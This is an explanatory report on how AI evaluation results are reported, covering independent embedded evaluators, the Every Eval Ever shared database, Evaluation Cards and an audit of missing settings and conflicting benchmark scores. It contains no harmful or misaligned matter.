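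A duty to report bias would be harder to write, because someone has to choose the test. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, note that the companies that make and sell AI also help design and promote its evaluations, which serve both as marketing and as tools of governance. A company that could pick its own bias test might comply by choosing one that its model passes. For a similar reason, one of the academics interviewed for the study wanted regulators to work with technical experts from outside the companies.

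Reuel and colleagues warn that publicising the gaps could encourage superficial compliance, and that heavier requirements could fall hardest on small developers and organisations in the Global South. A one-off form at launch would also miss what happens afterwards. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue for ongoing evaluation with a basis in law instead of occasional or purely technical tests. Their proposal is closer to the view, held by the coalition's critics, that impact depends on where and how people use a system.

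Another proposal is a safe harbour, which legally protects people who report problems in good faith. Reuel and colleagues think safe harbours, coordinated disclosure and regulatory sandboxes (trials under a regulator's supervision) could reduce developers' fear of legal or reputational harm. A safe harbour could help a company whose lawyers worry that a published bias result will be used against it in court. It would do less for a company that keeps quiet about emissions to avoid bad publicity, and it wouldn't supply the missing tests. It might work best alongside a duty to disclose, since protection alone gives a company no reason to start measuring.

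### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their firms, with access similar to an employee's. Later that month more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum, a group of twelve research organisations, is separate from EvalEval, but Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, an adviser on the reporting study, signed the letter in a personal capacity.

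The letter sets five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them share their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and evidence, with time-limited redactions only for reasons such as security, privacy and trade secrets.
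- They should have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
- Their access should match that of senior staff who carry out similar risk assessments.

An evaluator with this access could in principle inspect energy records or contracts with data-labelling firms, which outsiders can't do now, but current plans focus on other areas. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the governance research group GovAI three days after the letter, recommends starting with at least three: how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether models are aligned with their developers' intentions. None of these is among the seven social impact categories, even though Anka Reuel co-wrote both this paper and the reporting study. The forum's letter describes embedding as a complement to public transparency, not a replacement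 for it.

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, asks how to make sure the promised access produces useful results. This matters for social impact too, because even an evaluator with every internal document would have to decide what counts as a model's carbon footprint or as demeaning text. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Apollo is itself an evaluator, so it has an interest in asking for more of all three.

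On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

People also disagree about who counts as independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the funding of the forum's members and the careers of their staff. In this account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up evaluation organisations, and staff move between all three. For example, Page Hedley, who leads the forum member Guidelight, was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and a programme director at the philanthropic organisation Longview. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors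 in oil companies funded the groups that inspected those companies, and suggests judging independence by whether a reasonable outsider would trust the result.

Bak-Coleman's argument is about structure and public trust, and it exposes a real weakness in the letter. The letter's conditions rule out company ownership and payments that depend on findings, but not grants from charities whose donors hold stakes in AI companies. The letter's call for evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest might cover such grants if evaluators read it broadly. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that the links described in the post changed any evaluator's findings, and the links don't show this.

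## Whether shared records can make results comparable

LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta, has two published scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. It scored 63.7% with HELM, Stanford's evaluation harness, and 48.8% with EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness. According to IBM Research, Hugging Face researchers traced the gap to the harnesses only after a lengthy investigation. Anyone who compared LLaMA's score from one harness with another model's score from the other could easily have picked the worse model.

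The coalition responds by publishing the circumstances of a test along with its score. Every Eval Ever stores results in a common format, and Evaluation Cards displays them next to descriptions of the tests.

### The cost of running everything again

The most direct way to make scores comparable is to retest every model under the same conditions, but this is increasingly expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), published by Hugging Face and written by Avijit Ghosh and three co-authors, gives the example of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents (systems that use tools and work through many steps). The leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once. A single run can also overstate an agent's reliability. On one test of customer-service agents, success can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when an agent has to succeed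 eight times in a row. Running the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

Using only the most informative questions cuts the cost of older question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200, with almost no change to the ranking of models. For agent tests, the best comparable method cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. There is no general method for cutting the cost of benchmarks that require training a model.

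Ghosh and co-authors argue that the field also wastes money by repeating work. A laboratory, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may all pay for much the same runs, and most publish only an average score that nobody else can build on. They say that using each expensive result twice would save more than every compression technique combined. The post's own figures don't support this for agent benchmarks, because using a result twice halves the cost per use, and choosing tasks carefully already cuts costs by at least half. Old results also can't replace tests of a new model. The case for sharing is stronger for benchmarks that involve training, which have no cheaper alternative. Ghosh and co-author Leshem Choshen help lead Every Eval Ever, which the post recommends.

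### From a test log to a shared record

In April 2026 the company Writer tested Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Reuel and colleagues print the record of that test in their paper on Evaluation Cards. The record lists Writer as the source and marks the result as third-party. It also gives the model's standard name and identifies the software that served it, the harness and its version, and the exact copy of the dataset. The metric is accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and the score is 0.843.

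The format also has fields for settings such as the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. An optional second file holds the instance-level data.

Few people would enter all this by hand, so Batzner and colleagues provide converters that produce records from the logs of HELM, the LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect AI, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute. Volunteers have written more converters for popular leaderboards. Software then checks that the required fields are present and correctly formatted, and warns of likely duplicates. A maintainer reviews the submission and adds it to the database on Hugging Face, but these checks can't show that a score is correct.

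Nobody can edit a record once the maintainers have accepted it. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a corrected record, and the old one stays with a note pointing to its replacement. If two sound evaluations disagree, the maintainers keep both and don't choose between them. Both LLaMA scores are therefore valid records, each labelled with its harness.

On 4 May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The number of distinct models is lower, because the list of the most tested ones includes both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", as well as "Human". About 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers. The most common benchmarks mainly test capability, although one compares performance across languages. So far the database is more useful for studying capability scores than for studying the social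 impacts that the coalition started with.

### What the records can reveal

A clear label is sometimes enough to prevent a false comparison. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. The formula is

perplexity = exp(L / N),

where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Some software counts the length in tokens and some in words. Batzner and colleagues give both versions for two models:

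| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

Llama's perplexity is about half of OPT's per token but only 28% lower per word, because the two models divide text into tokens differently. The figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word for Llama and 1.05 for OPT. If a record states the unit, readers won't mistakenly compare one model's per-token figure with the other's per-word figure.

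Other differences show up only in the instance-level data, not in average scores. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the scores item by item with HELM's official ones. On one benchmark, the rerun had used different examples despite following the same recipe, because a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows. On another, the official answers from a model called Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the new answers contained text and scored slightly higher. The records only showed where the results differed, and Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always identify a cause when details of how a model was served are missing.

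With agents, even the ranking of two models can depend on the software they run in. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in Claude Code, ahead of Opus 4.1 at 42.2%, but in CORE-Agent it scored 42.2%, behind Opus 4.1 at 51.1%. These results would look contradictory in a table that listed only models and scores.

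### How Evaluation Cards presents a score

Evaluation Cards combines the run records with benchmark descriptions and with information about models from public catalogues. The descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a tool that uses a language model to summarise papers and dataset pages and then checks the facts.

The software first has to recognise that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" are the same model. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names each for models, metrics and benchmarks, and found that the software handled 98.3% of models and 86.7% of metrics correctly, but only 77.4% of benchmarks. They had refined the matching rules on the same collection of data, so the software may do worse on new names. A matching error can merge two different tests and create a false disagreement, or split one test in two and hide a real one.

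Each score then gets a path with up to five levels. For the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, these are:

1. the family of related tests, MATH
2. the composite, a collection of benchmarks published by the company Artificial Analysis
3. the benchmark, MATH-500
4. the split, or part of the benchmark, which here is advanced mathematics
5. the metric, accuracy

A reader can see from the path that the impressive figure covers only part of one version of MATH. But the attached description can be less precise than the path. The description for Writer's Kimi result is of all 448 questions in GPQA, but the score of 0.843 is 167 correct answers out of 198, the size of the Diamond subset.

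Evaluation Cards also calculates four signals:

| Signal | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record gives the temperature and maximum answer length, plus three more items for agents | Repeating a test exactly takes more than these settings |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark and its results have content | It measures documentation, not the quality of the test |
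| Provenance | Who reported the score, whether anyone else did, and what risks the benchmark carries | It relies on reporters to state their relationship to the developer |
| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5% of the scale | It ignores differences due to chance |

Readers can choose between two modes that use the same data. The default summary mode explains the signals in plain language for policymakers and other non-specialists. The research mode lists the missing settings and the differences between setups. Reuel and colleagues based this design partly on interviews. Their abstract gives the number of interviews as ten, but the main text gives twelve, which is also the number of participants listed.

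### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues used the four signals to audit 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks in June 2026. The paper gives the number of results as 101,955 in the main text and 101,843 in the abstract, a difference too small to affect the findings.

Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, which the EvalEval Coalition published on the project's website, gives a lower figure, with 78% of 134,652 combinations leaving out at least one item. The two figures don't show that reporting has improved, because the collection is larger and the list of settings has changed.

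The median benchmark scored 10.7% for completeness of documentation, equivalent to three of the 28 fields. The median is low mostly because Auto-BenchmarkCards had described only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. Some of the benchmarks without a description may be thoroughly documented in their own papers.

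Of the 49,865 model–benchmark pairs in the database, 98.2% had scores from only one party, so readers can rarely use it to check a score against an independent one. The database is incomplete, and other results may exist elsewhere.

Where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 groups of scores (51.9%) differed by more than the 5% threshold. Counted by model–benchmark pair, only 7.2% of those with several reporters had such a difference, so the higher figure doesn't mean that half of all published scores are unreliable. Some gaps are too large to be chance. GPT-5's score on MATH-500, for example, ranges from 84.7% to 98.9%. Others are harder to interpret. On a test with 200 questions, a gap of five percentage points is only ten answers. The audit also highlights scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2" on another benchmark, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very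 different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones.

### What a blank field means

EvalEval describes every missing field as "a claim not made" and promises never to fill one with an estimate. That is a sensible rule, since a guessed temperature would be worse than none. But a guide for policymakers from the EvalEval Coalition goes further and calls an undisclosed detail a claim "intentionally not made". The data can't support that, because a field can be blank for several reasons:

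- The developer or evaluator kept the information private.
- Nobody saved it when the test ran.
- The original source contained it, but the contributor copied only the score.
- The field doesn't apply. For example, a model that runs on the evaluator's own computers has no outside hosting platform.

The paper on Evaluation Cards contains a likely example of the third. HELM's run files can include the temperature and answer length, and the coalition's converter can read them. But the paper's GPT-4o record comes from a summary file for HELM's leaderboard, and the record lists the harness version and hosting platform as "unknown".

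The same problem affects comparisons between developers and outsiders. For 180 model–benchmark pairs with both types of result, first-party records included none of the basic settings, while third-party records included 16.6% on average. Developers may disclose less, but contributors may also have copied developers' scores from documents and outsiders' scores from detailed logs. IBM Research writes that model providers identified the hosting platform 2% of the time, but most of the records behind that figure came from alphaXiv, not the providers. A field explaining why each value is missing would make the data much more useful for holding developers to account.

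There can also be good reasons to withhold information. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal from its Canadian counterpart for maximum transparency, with exceptions for sensitive material. Publishing a dataset about biological weapons could help someone misuse it, and publishing test questions could let future models train on them.

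As with the 0–3 scores for developers' reports, thorough documentation doesn't make a test valid. The completeness score covers the benchmark's goals and limitations, which may help a careful reader notice that a test is invalid. But Auto-BenchmarkCards checks whether its summaries are accurate, not whether they mention the most important weaknesses. There is also no separate field for whether test questions leaked into training data.

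Reuel and colleagues warn that developers might present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. They give no letter grades or pass marks, partly to discourage this, but they publish completeness as a percentage, which a developer could easily advertise.

### Permissive records or checklists?

The coalition accepts partial records because it thinks a strict standard would leave out most existing results. Reuel and colleagues add that earlier forms and checklists created extra work and that few people adopted them. A partial record can still be useful. One that listed only the harness would have explained the LLaMA gap.

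The drawback is that evaluators have little reason to provide more. A checklist can prompt them to record settings that a database couldn't recover later. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) specifies the minimum materials needed to reproduce and validate an evaluation of a system with several stages, such as one that searches documents before answering. These materials can include the prompts, the instructions for any AI judge and a copy of the documents searched.

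Official guidance also asks for more than the coalition's database requires. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, completed its *Best Practice* for third parties who run automated tests. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to define what they want to measure, justify their choice of test, keep full logs, and record the model version, provider, code version and settings. These steps cover validity as well as record-keeping, but they take time and skill, and the network leaves open which ones evaluators with few resources should put first.

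The guidance also says that evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but may need to prompt models differently to find out what each can do at its best. Using identical settings can therefore be unfair to one of the models, and a comparison can be reasonable even if the settings differ. Readers still have to judge whether a comparison is fair, though a shared record gives them the facts they need to do so.

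Evaluators need a checklist before they run a test, while a permissive format is better for collecting results that already exist. A journal or government buyer could require complete records for new evaluations while the database continued to accept partial ones. The official guidance recommends Inspect, among other tools, and Every Eval Ever already has a converter for Inspect's logs, so evaluators who follow that recommendation could share their results with little extra work.

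### Who uses the records

The clearest adoption so far is by Hugging Face, one of the coalition's hosts. In February 2026 it launched Community Evals, which lets a benchmark's page collect scores from across the site and display them as a leaderboard (InfoQ, *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*, 2026). In mid-2026 Hugging Face announced that it was featuring Every Eval Ever results on its model pages, where people choosing a model can see them, including people who may never have heard of the coalition.

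Organisations that submit data through their own Hugging Face account get a verified tick, according to the EvalEval Coalition. The tick confirms who supplied the numbers, but it does not show whether the test was valid or the settings were complete.

Adoption by AI laboratories and leaderboards is harder to measure from the database. Of the 213 results for GPT-5 in the June audit, 27 are first-party, but that label means only that OpenAI produced the score, and someone else may have copied it from a public document. Many leaderboards are in the database because volunteers wrote software to collect their results, which doesn't require their operators to change anything.

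Governments have shown interest. Reuel and colleagues interviewed people who run evaluations at government agencies and report continuing discussions with the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These discussions do not commit either agency to publishing results in the coalition's format. The EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* describes Evaluation Cards as a beta version, which may give agencies a reason to wait before relying on it.

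The coalition's shared task has produced the database paper, and by May 2026 contributors had submitted more than a hundred sets of data. Researchers have a reason to contribute because they may become co-authors. Companies have different incentives, and IBM Research notes that they can still withhold the settings of their proprietary systems.
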